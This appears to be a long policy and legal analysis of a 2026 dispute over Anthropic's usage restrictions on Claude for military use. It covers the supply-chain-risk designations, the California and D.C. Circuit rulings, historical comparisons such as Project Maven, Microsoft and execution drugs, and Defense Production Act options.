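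They are right about where the decision belongs, but a company still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Signing an any-lawful-use clause also settles the matter provisionally, in the Department's favour. A supplier could show that it is waiting for lawmakers by writing its restriction to lapse once Congress legislates on the subject, whichever way Congress goes. The known wording of Anthropic's restrictions contains no such provision. If Congress expressly authorised the profiling, the gap would close, and a company that still refused would have to argue that the new law was wrong.

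### Freedom to choose what to sell

In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft was not a government and that "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." A private party may decline a contract for any reason the law does not forbid, so this argument does not depend on claims about harm, reliability or gaps in the law. A company that may refuse to sell at all may normally offer to sell for some purposes only, and the buyer may reject those terms.

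Even if a company may refuse to sell at all, it doesn't clearly follow that it may sell on conditions. A customer may come to depend on a restricted product, whereas it would have built on something else if the company had refused to sell. The law also limits some businesses' freedom to refuse customers. Telephone companies have to carry everyone's calls, and hotels may not turn guests away because of their race. If frontier models became as essential as telephone lines, legislators might reasonably require AI companies to serve all lawful customers too.

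Lawmakers create these exceptions openly and in advance, and in February 2026 none required Anthropic to sell Claude for the two forbidden uses. A customer's dependence is a reason for the seller to provide fair notice and an orderly exit, but it does not oblige the seller to agree to whatever the customer wants next. The argument is therefore hard to defeat, but it shows only that Anthropic was free to refuse, which would be equally true of a company that refused out of spite.

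### Unelected, self-interested and inconsistent

The democratic objection applies to all these arguments, since nobody elected Anthropic. Critics add that companies' limits follow their commercial interests and their founders' opinions. Abiri expects companies to abandon voluntary principles once they become inconvenient, and gives OpenAI as an example. Its chief executive called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and the company announced personalised advertisements in January 2026.

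Anthropic's record supports part of this. It gave up most of its restrictions when an important customer objected, but it kept two even though it stood to lose billions of dollars. The founders' opinions explain that decision better than commercial interest does. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That statement may well be sincere, but the public still has no say in which limits the company keeps.

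The limits can also look uneven. Anthropic accepted that Claude could help rank targets abroad but would not let it profile Americans, even though mistakes in targeting are more likely to kill people. Amodei's appeal to democratic values may justify protecting Americans first, but it is unlikely to satisfy people who live near the targets.

Abiri has a more specific complaint about Claude's "constitution", a 79-page document Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values it wants Claude to have. The document compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But it covers the "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the company applies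 its elaborate ethics to consumers but not where power and government contracts are at stake.

He goes a little further than his evidence. "Wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that the military models learned much of the same material, and the constitution describes some specialised models as not "fully" fitting it, which suggests partial overlap. There is also a respectable reason to treat the military differently, since a model that refuses orders according to its own view of legitimacy would be unpredictable in the way the Department feared. But Anthropic has not published what replaced the constitution in Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military's model would refuse to help an official seize power, the case the soldier comparison was about.

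Abiri also points out that Anthropic knows how to consult the public. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model, and the resulting set overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The participants were not elected lawmakers, and they were writing rules for a chatbot rather than a weapon, but the experiment suggests that a company's values can differ a good deal from the public's.

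These arguments are strong against giving companies the final decision on military AI but weaker against letting them decline a sale, because a buyer that can use another supplier is not bound by one company's unusual views.

### Border enforcement and arms transfers

People tend to favor corporate conscience more when they share the company's politics. A supplier whose founders think deportation is cruel might forbid the use of its model to find people whom immigration judges have lawfully ordered to leave the country. Another, whose founders oppose American involvement in Ukraine, might forbid the use of its model to plan lawful weapons shipments there. Few people would approve of both refusals. Someone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse should check which arguments would also protect a refusal they dislike.

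| Refused use | Maker's knowledge | Shared responsibility | Gap in the law | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Supports refusal while models are unreliable | Supports refusal if the weapon would probably kill the wrong people | Partial support: detailed policy, but no statute | Permits refusal |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Weak support | Supports refusal if the profiling violates rights | Supports refusal | Permits refusal |
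| Lawful deportations | Supports refusal only if the model picks out the wrong people | Depends on whether deportation is wrong | No support: Congress has legislated in detail | Permits refusal |
| Lawful arms shipments to Ukraine | No obvious support | Depends on whether the shipments are wrong | No support: statutes govern arms transfers | Permits refusal |

The arguments from the maker's knowledge and from the gap in the law distinguish Anthropic's two restrictions from the refusals over deportation and Ukraine without depending on political views. These arguments are also the most likely to stop applying over time. The argument from free choice applies equally to all four, so anyone who uses it to defend Anthropic's restrictions must also accept the other two refusals.

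Shared responsibility is the troublesome one, because people who disagree about deportation will disagree about who is complicit in it. International human rights standards narrow the disagreement somewhat. They forbid sending refugees back to persecution but not deportation in general, so a company could use them to justify a narrow restriction but not the sweeping one in the example. They also give less support to a supplier that just thinks America should not be involved in Ukraine. They won't resolve every case, since governments and campaigners dispute what the standards require.

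A consistent defender of Anthropic would therefore say that both imaginary suppliers may refuse, but could still call either one foolish. The Department would be free to buy from someone else. The examples are close to a real case, since the usage limits Anthropic declined to relax in September 2025 affected ICE.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for analysing drone footage under the Pentagon's Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest the following spring. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash* cited an account in which she gave the backlash as the reason.

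Google kept working on the contract until its term ended, then withdrew. It did not commit to refusing other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). The Department continued the programme with other contractors, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, in which Claude later ran, developed from it. The government did not punish Google. In December 2022 the Department chose it as one of four companies for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

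A week after Greene's announcement, Google published principles for AI. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* reports that the company pledged not to pursue weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. Google dropped both pledges on 4 February 2025, less than seven years later. Fortune (2025) quotes Google's explanation that "democracies should lead in AI development", and notes that the change came weeks after the company's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Google replaced the pledges with a commitment to pursue AI "responsibly", which Senator Markey called vague in his office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*.

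Google's history supports the critics who expect corporate principles to fade. Its employees forced the decision in 2018, but by 2026 they no longer could. The history also shows an advantage of contractual limits, because Google could abandon its pledges with a blog post, while a restriction in a contract lasts until the contract ends or both sides agree to change it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

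On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use. On 25 September, after the company found evidence of a breach, Smith told staff that it had "ceased and disabled" some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

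Smith's main reason was that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" in any country. This principle is broader than Anthropic's and fits the Guiding Principles better. But it was hard to enforce, because Microsoft searched only its own business records to respect its customer's privacy, and Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not get. But unlike Anthropic, Microsoft ran the service itself, so it could switch off the subscriptions once it had the evidence.

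Microsoft's motives were probably mixed. Employees and activists had protested for months, and according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, the company is also thought to have feared legal trouble in Europe, where the servers were. But not all investors were demanding more, and The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that in December shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked.

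The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. By May 2026, Israeli defense units had reportedly moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry did not end its relationship with Microsoft, though. Both sides reportedly wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists cloud and AI services that the company still provides, including translation.

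Israel had prepared for such a refusal four years earlier. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Google & Amazon agreed to 'stringent & unorthodox controls'*, describe leaked documents on Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud deal that Israel made with the two companies in 2021. Israeli officials feared that employees or shareholders might pressure the companies to withdraw. The terms reportedly let the government use any service "permitted by Israeli law" and forbid the companies to suspend its access, even if it breaks their terms of service. That amounts to an any-lawful-use clause with no right to withdraw. Google denies having given up its policies and says that they govern the contract. If the documents are accurate, Google agreed to these terms while its 2018 pledge on surveillance was still in force.

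Microsoft was not entirely consistent either. In the weeks after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying others. That was much closer to the approval role Michael feared than anything in Anthropic's contract. The later cut-off may also have unintentionally hindered an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in those attacks. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* reports that it has complicated the authentication of six recordings in the case.

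### Drug makers and lethal injection

Executions are the hardest test for a right to refuse, because the use is lawful. State legislatures have authorised the death penalty, juries impose it, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld lethal injection. The drug companies that refused to supply executions could argue only that they would share responsibility for them and were free to choose whether to take part. They did not claim that their drugs failed to work or that lawmakers had overlooked the subject.

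Drug companies used different methods to keep their products out of executions. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, withdrew from the market in January 2011. It had planned to make the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Hospitals lost the drug too, and anaesthetists complained. That July, the Danish company Lundbeck kept selling pentobarbital for medical use, but through a distributor that turned away orders from prisons in states that carried out executions. Pfizer put similar controls on seven drugs in May 2016. These controls were in effect usage restrictions, and they spared patients the harm that Hospira's complete withdrawal had caused.

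States generally did not punish the companies or try to compel them to sell. They switched to other drugs, bought drugs from pharmacies that mix them to order, and passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Several authorised other execution methods, and in January 2024 Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas. The federal government found its own source of pentobarbital and executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021.

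The refusals delayed some executions for years. South Carolina, which could not get the drugs, executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, and resumed after it passed a secrecy law. The refusals may also have made some executions worse. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), prisoners argued that midazolam, a sedative that states had adopted as a substitute, would not keep them unconscious while other drugs killed them. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. During the hearing, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether judges should tolerate "a guerrilla war against the death penalty". He was describing pressure from campaigners as much as the companies' own decisions, but his complaint was essentially the same as Hegseth's, that private parties were obstructing what elected governments had lawfully chosen to do.

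## Choosing another supplier and punishing one

States that could not buy execution drugs mostly looked for another source, and everyone in the 2026 dispute agrees that the Department could likewise have looked for a replacement for Claude. In a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, former senior national security officials who backed Anthropic in court accepted that the government could drop the company "should it prefer a different product", but they objected to everything the government did beyond that.

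### Where a choice becomes a penalty

When the government chooses a supplier, it decides what to buy and what goes into the work it pays for. It punishes a supplier when it responds to something the supplier said or did by taking away more than that business, such as the supplier's other customers or its chance to compete for later contracts. Someone who stops eating at a restaurant is making a choice, but if he also threatens to fire any of his employees who eat there, he is punishing the owner.

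Whether a measure against a supplier is lawful depends on the government's reason for it as well as its reach. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for what they say, so even a simple cancellation can be unlawful. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

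Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. That estimate includes Department work done through partners, but it still suggests a far larger loss than cancelling one agreement worth at most $200 million would cause.

| Measure | What it stopped | Reach beyond the Department's own work | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the Department's contracts | Direct sales to the Department | None | Nobody disputes the power |
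| The President's order | Sales to every federal agency | All civilian agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation, imposed without due process |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | All business between Anthropic and any company that supplies the military | Private commerce | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| § 3252 designation | Use of Claude in procurements for national-security systems | None directly, but it labelled Anthropic a security risk | Lin set it aside |
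| § 4713 designation | Use of Claude in the Department's systems, including by contractors | The same | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The President's order covered the National Endowment for the Arts as well as the Army. A government may want one purchasing rule for all its agencies, so that breadth alone does not make the order a penalty. Anthropic claimed that the President had no power to give such an order, but Lin rejected the claim because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked that power. But the President also attacked the company's politics. He threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out, a threat that a customer who is only changing suppliers has no reason to make.

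Hegseth's order to contractors was a penalty by any reasonable definition. A company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails would have had to give up either the Army's business or Claude. The government's lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no authority to order it. But they refused to agree to an injunction against the order and told Lin that the Department would "take action as needed".

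The designations are harder to classify. Any buyer may specify the parts in a product, and if the Department doesn't want Claude in its intelligence systems, it has to keep Claude out of what Palantir builds for it too. But a designation also includes an official finding that the supplier endangers national security, which can frighten customers the ban doesn't cover. After the appeals court's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

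The Department could have removed Claude through its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's help. The government told Lin that these powers would not have kept Anthropic out as a subcontractor. She replied that the usual rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that an agency has barred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the government's point has some merit. The Department could still have excluded Anthropic as a subcontractor through the terms of its own contracts.

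### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both statutes on 3 March. The statutes define the term similarly, but the differences largely determined the outcomes of the two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do to the product or system | Sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
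| The result | Surveillance, denial, disruption or degraded function | Surveillance, denial, disruption or manipulated function |
| What the government may protect | National-security systems | A broader class of information technology |
| Who may act | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute omits the usual advance notice | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
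| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Congress wrote the earlier law in 2010 because it worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code in a global supply chain. In 2012 the Department's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A chip maker that secretly planted a back door for a foreign government would clearly meet both definitions. An American company that openly refuses a contract term fits them much less naturally, particularly the word "adversary".

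When Congress changes the wording of a definition, courts usually presume that it meant to change the meaning. The change from "adversary" to "any person" suggests that the 2018 law covers suppliers with no hostile ties. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" is less clear, because "manipulate" can mean either to tamper with a product dishonestly or simply to adjust it, and the appeal depended mostly on how to read that word.

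### Michael's memorandum of 2 March

Emil Michael's memorandum supplied nearly all of the government's reasons. He argued that AI models are opaque and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", so the Department has to trust whoever makes them. He also argued that Anthropic had forfeited that trust by its conduct during the dispute.

He also argued, more directly, that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it an "operational veto", and that this alone met the definition in § 3252. On that reading, the contract itself is the supply chain risk, so the government does not need to predict sabotage.

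The argument from trust is reasonable in form, because a buyer that cannot fully inspect a product has to consider the maker's character. But much of Michael's evidence shows only that Anthropic openly disagreed with the Department, which is little reason to think it would deceive the Department.

The circumstances of the memorandum also count against it. Michael finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome on X, and was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, who had no part in those talks. Michael later said a 2025 reorganisation had moved this work to his office, but Lin found no change to the regulations. A vendor's report on Anthropic in the file, dated 26 February, also contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

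### The California ruling

Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on 27 August without a trial because she found no dispute about the facts that mattered. She considered the President's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation together.

Lin began with free speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was publicly debating how the government should use frontier AI, a question that matters to far more people than the parties to one contract.

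Lin drew her evidence of motive mostly from officials' words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Department. Lin also asked why the government had announced the measures on social media before it had prepared the required findings. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

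The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. It said the Department would have seen the same risk. Lin was unconvinced, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the Department calling them a security risk. Nobody mentioned a designation until the disagreement had reached the newspapers. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March to say that they were very close to a deal, which made it hard to believe that he considered the company a saboteur.

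One of her inferences is weaker. Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic did not sign, which implies that signing would have prevented it. Yet she took the government's fear of hidden changes to Claude as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures. A lawyer's later account of the technical risk is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done on 27 February. The rest of her evidence still supports the finding that speech was a substantial motive, even if the refusal was another.

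Lin next considered due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. Damage to reputation does not usually trigger it alone, but does when combined with the loss of a legal right. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work "in common with all other persons", so the government owed it notice and a chance to reply before acting, unless there was an emergency.

Anthropic learned the factual basis for the § 3252 designation only after it sued. If the Department had asked first, the company could have explained that it had no way to interfere with a deployed model. Lin found no evidence of an emergency. The Department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months during the phase-out, which suggests that it had time to ask.

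Finally, she held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which in her view covers covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. Many technology vendors could hide something in an update, but she wrote that Anthropic differed from the others because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If doing so made a company an "adversary", the definition would no longer limit the Secretary.

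The Department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He sent six congressional committees identical notices that left out the discussion of alternatives the statute requires. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin replied that better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

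Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and granted a permanent injunction. She also ruled that the Department and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic. Five other agencies, including NASA, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington considered only the § 4713 designation, and its judges showed early on that they were reluctant to interfere. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg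 Government reported.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected all of Anthropic's claims in an opinion by Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao. The opinion starts from the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, such as its refusal to help make biological weapons. Some restrictions had blocked requests from government users, and the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

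The majority read "manipulate" in the statute as requiring no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority considered it enough that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves and that this can deny the Department a function it wants, whether the company acted to protect civilians or to help an enemy.

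Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that the company could change Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version. Katsas wrote that the Department could refuse the new version, but that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He had a point, but every supplier's models raise the same problem, and the normal solution is to test each version before use.

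The majority also accepted that no milder measure would be enough. In its view, Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of working out, contractor by contractor, where Claude was safe to use. This makes administrative sense, since such a review would have been slow and the war with Iran was under way. But a complete ban is nearly always quicker than a narrower restriction, so if speed and certainty are enough to justify one, an agency will rarely have to choose the milder measure.

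The majority did not need to decide whether the Department had been right to skip notice. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received the notice on 4 March and the formal determination on 19 March. It then replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes the second petition, which the company filed later that month to challenge this refusal. The court combined it with the first. Because Anthropic had now made its case to the Department and failed, the majority held that the company could not show an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority also held that due process allowed the Department to act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards, because the Department needed to move quickly.

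The free-speech claim failed on causation. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department "deemed essential", not for supporting more regulation of AI.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. For example, if a lease lets a landlord evict tenants who "smash, burn or otherwise alter" the kitchen, the landlord probably can't evict a tenant for openly fitting a new tap. Henderson read § 4713 as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement"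 of limits that the government dislikes.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements when it passed the law pointed to a different kind of threat. He concedes that such statements don't settle what a law means.

The majority can reply that Congress required a hostile actor in 2010 and chose different words in 2018. This is a strong reply about who can pose a risk, but a weaker one about what that person must do. An American employee who secretly sabotages a system out of anger at his boss is "any person" but not a foreign adversary, so the wider phrase covers more people even if "manipulate" still requires deceit. Henderson has the better reading, though the change from "subvert" to "manipulate" makes the question fairly close.

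She also warned about the company that replaces Anthropic. It would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts' rulings on what counts as a supply chain risk are consistent. Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" planning sabotage, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under § 3252. It held only that § 4713 is broader. Henderson disagreed with her two colleagues on the D.C. Circuit panel about what § 4713 means.

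The rulings conflict more seriously on why the government acted. Part of the difference is that Lin was judging the President's and Hegseth's posts, which are full of insults, as well as a formal designation, while the appeals court was judging only a designation. But the reasons for both designations came mainly from Michael's memorandum, so the choice of statute cannot explain why only one court found retaliation.

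The majority and Lin also described Anthropic's speech differently. The majority asked whether the Department had punished the company for supporting AI regulation, which is easy to doubt. Lin asked whether it had punished Anthropic for taking the contract dispute to the public. Michael indicated that it had when he listed the company's conduct "through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, so Lin's question fits the evidence better.

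Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and made it depend on whether Anthropic signed. This is the one good fact that still supports the majority, and it means the refusal was almost certainly a cause. It is harder to tell whether a company that refused politely and said nothing to reporters would have lost only its contract. The emails suggest it might have, since Amodei and Michael were still exchanging drafts after the designation.

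The Department gave OpenAI a surveillance clause on the same day as Michael's memorandum, which is another reason to doubt that the "all lawful purposes" term was as essential as the majority assumed. OpenAI had also accepted that term, but the Department was evidently willing to discuss limits on surveillance, one of the two subjects on which it disagreed with Anthropic.

Differences between the statutes explain only part of the conflict over fair procedure. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and § 3252 has no such rule. But the Constitution's requirements apply under both statutes, and Lin and the majority disagreed about whether the same few days in March were an emergency.

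The majority's position is also in tension with an earlier decision of its own court. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". As Lin describes the case, the court held that the Department should have given Hesai notice first, because the Department had shown no particular urgency. The judges would not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case found the lack of notice harmless. The two decisions may be reconcilable, because the Department did invoke urgency against Anthropic and the company had already had a reply rejected.

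Both statutes also require the government to consider milder measures. Lin found no sign that anyone had done so, while the majority accepted the case for a complete break. The majority was also reviewing Hegseth's decision of 3 June, so it may have had a fuller explanation than she did.

### What other suppliers now risk

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department can probably exclude a technology supplier that refuses a term the Department considers essential, builds limits into its product and keeps releasing new versions. That describes nearly every company that makes a frontier model, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and often release new ones. OpenAI is arguably more exposed than Anthropic was, because it says it runs its own filters on the service it provides to the military. If OpenAI refused a new demand, the Department could cite those filters as a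 means of denying a function.

The ruling is less clear about ordinary software. Suppose a company sells mapping software to the Army, refuses to license it for one purpose and updates it every month, but has never built in a restriction. It could add one in the next update, so the risk exists in theory. But the majority relied on Claude having already refused government requests, and on a dispute about a real operation. The mapping company could argue that neither applies to it. How much that would help depends on how far judges defer to the Secretary's predictions.

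The statute covers only information technology, so an agency could not use it against a caterer that refuses a contract term. It lets an agency exclude a supplier only from that agency's own contracts and the subcontracts under them, so it does not authorize a boycott like the one Hegseth announced. The First Amendment still forbids an agency to exclude a company because of its opinions.

That last protection may be hard to use. An agency that wanted to punish a critic could demand a term it knew the company would reject, then give the refusal as its reason. To win, the company would have to show that the term was a pretext, perhaps with evidence that the agency had never enforced it against anyone else. Anthropic had unusually good evidence of mixed motives because officials had put their anger in writing, but it still lost. Future officials will probably be more careful about what they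 write, which would leave other companies with weaker evidence.

Contractors' groups had feared something like this from the start. The associations that supported Anthropic in California told Lin that their members could face similar measures without any prior "findings or process". The Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. CCIA expressed concern on the day of the ruling (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). A week later it argued that the decision had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says companies may also become more careful about publicising their disputes with the Department.

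In its court filings, the government answers that the designations are much narrower than these groups fear, because they keep a supplier out of certain government work and do not affect the rest of its business. The government also says that it acted on a specific loss of trust, that Anthropic's public statements did not influence its decision, and that predicting supply chain risks is the Department's area of expertise.

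This is fairly reassuring about how far a designation reaches, but much less so about what can lead to one, because a company cannot know in advance when a disagreement will make the Department stop trusting it. Hegseth named Anthropic a threat to national security only eight months after the Department signed an agreement with it. A smaller company that depends on defense work would have to weigh that risk before refusing even a bad term, and would often accept the term.

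Congress sent every challenge under § 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can interpret the statute differently. Such a disagreement would normally develop over several years and prompt the Supreme Court to review the question. If the majority's reading is wrong, only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can correct it.

### The petition for rehearing and the other appeal

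On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition criticizes the majority for giving the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where he has no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions and with Lin's ruling. The Department told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

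Full courts seldom rehear a panel's decision, but we have some reason to expect it here. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. The court does not appear to have acted on the petition by early December, so the § 4713 designation remains in force. If the court denies the petition, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

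The California case is also unfinished. In April the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. It is unclear from public reports whether the government has appealed Lin's final judgment, issued in August. For now, other federal agencies may buy Claude again, and defense contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Department.

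## Compulsory supply, standard clauses and legislation

Even if Anthropic wins its remaining appeals, the next supplier that wants a usage restriction will have to negotiate it alone. A general rule could settle the question for every supplier. The President might compel supply under the Defense Production Act, the General Services Administration (GSA) can put a standard clause in its contracts, and Congress can pass a law. The government could also change how it obtains models so that no single company's terms matter much.

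| Route | Who sets the limit | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the Defense Production Act | The President, within what courts allow | The President; Congress, by amending the Act | Mainly the agency using the model |
| Standard GSA clause | GSA, and the official who writes each order | GSA | Mainly the agency, from its logs |
| Statute | Congress | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Inspectors general, congressional committees and sometimes courts |
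| Several competing suppliers | Each supplier and the agency, by contract | The same parties | Depends on each contract |
| Model run by the government | The government | The government, within the law | The agency and its official overseers |
| Limits with an independent auditor | The parties or Congress | Whoever set them | The auditor |

### What the Defense Production Act lets the President order

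Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, assumes that Hegseth was threatening to use Title I, which contains the Act's main powers of compulsion.

Title I lets the President give a government order priority over a company's other orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Title I also lets him require a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used these broader powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. It has seldom used the allocation power since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

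President Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but only to make companies report on their training and safety tests, using the information-gathering powers in Title VII. That precedent makes it harder to argue that AI lies outside the Act, though reporting is a much milder obligation than compulsory supply.

An order to supply an existing model on its usual terms would be the easiest to defend. If Anthropic had stopped serving the Department in March, the President could probably have ordered it to continue and to put the Department ahead of its other customers. The two restrictions might well have stayed in force under such an order, because the Act's regulations normally let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

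Whether the government could order Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions is a closer question. The government could argue that only the terms would change, not the model, and that the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he sees fit. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government. Anthropic's conduct also favours the government, because it had already loosened its usage policy for the Department without treating the result as a different product.

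Such an order would have required no technical work, since the restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. It would mainly have taken away Anthropic's right to object.

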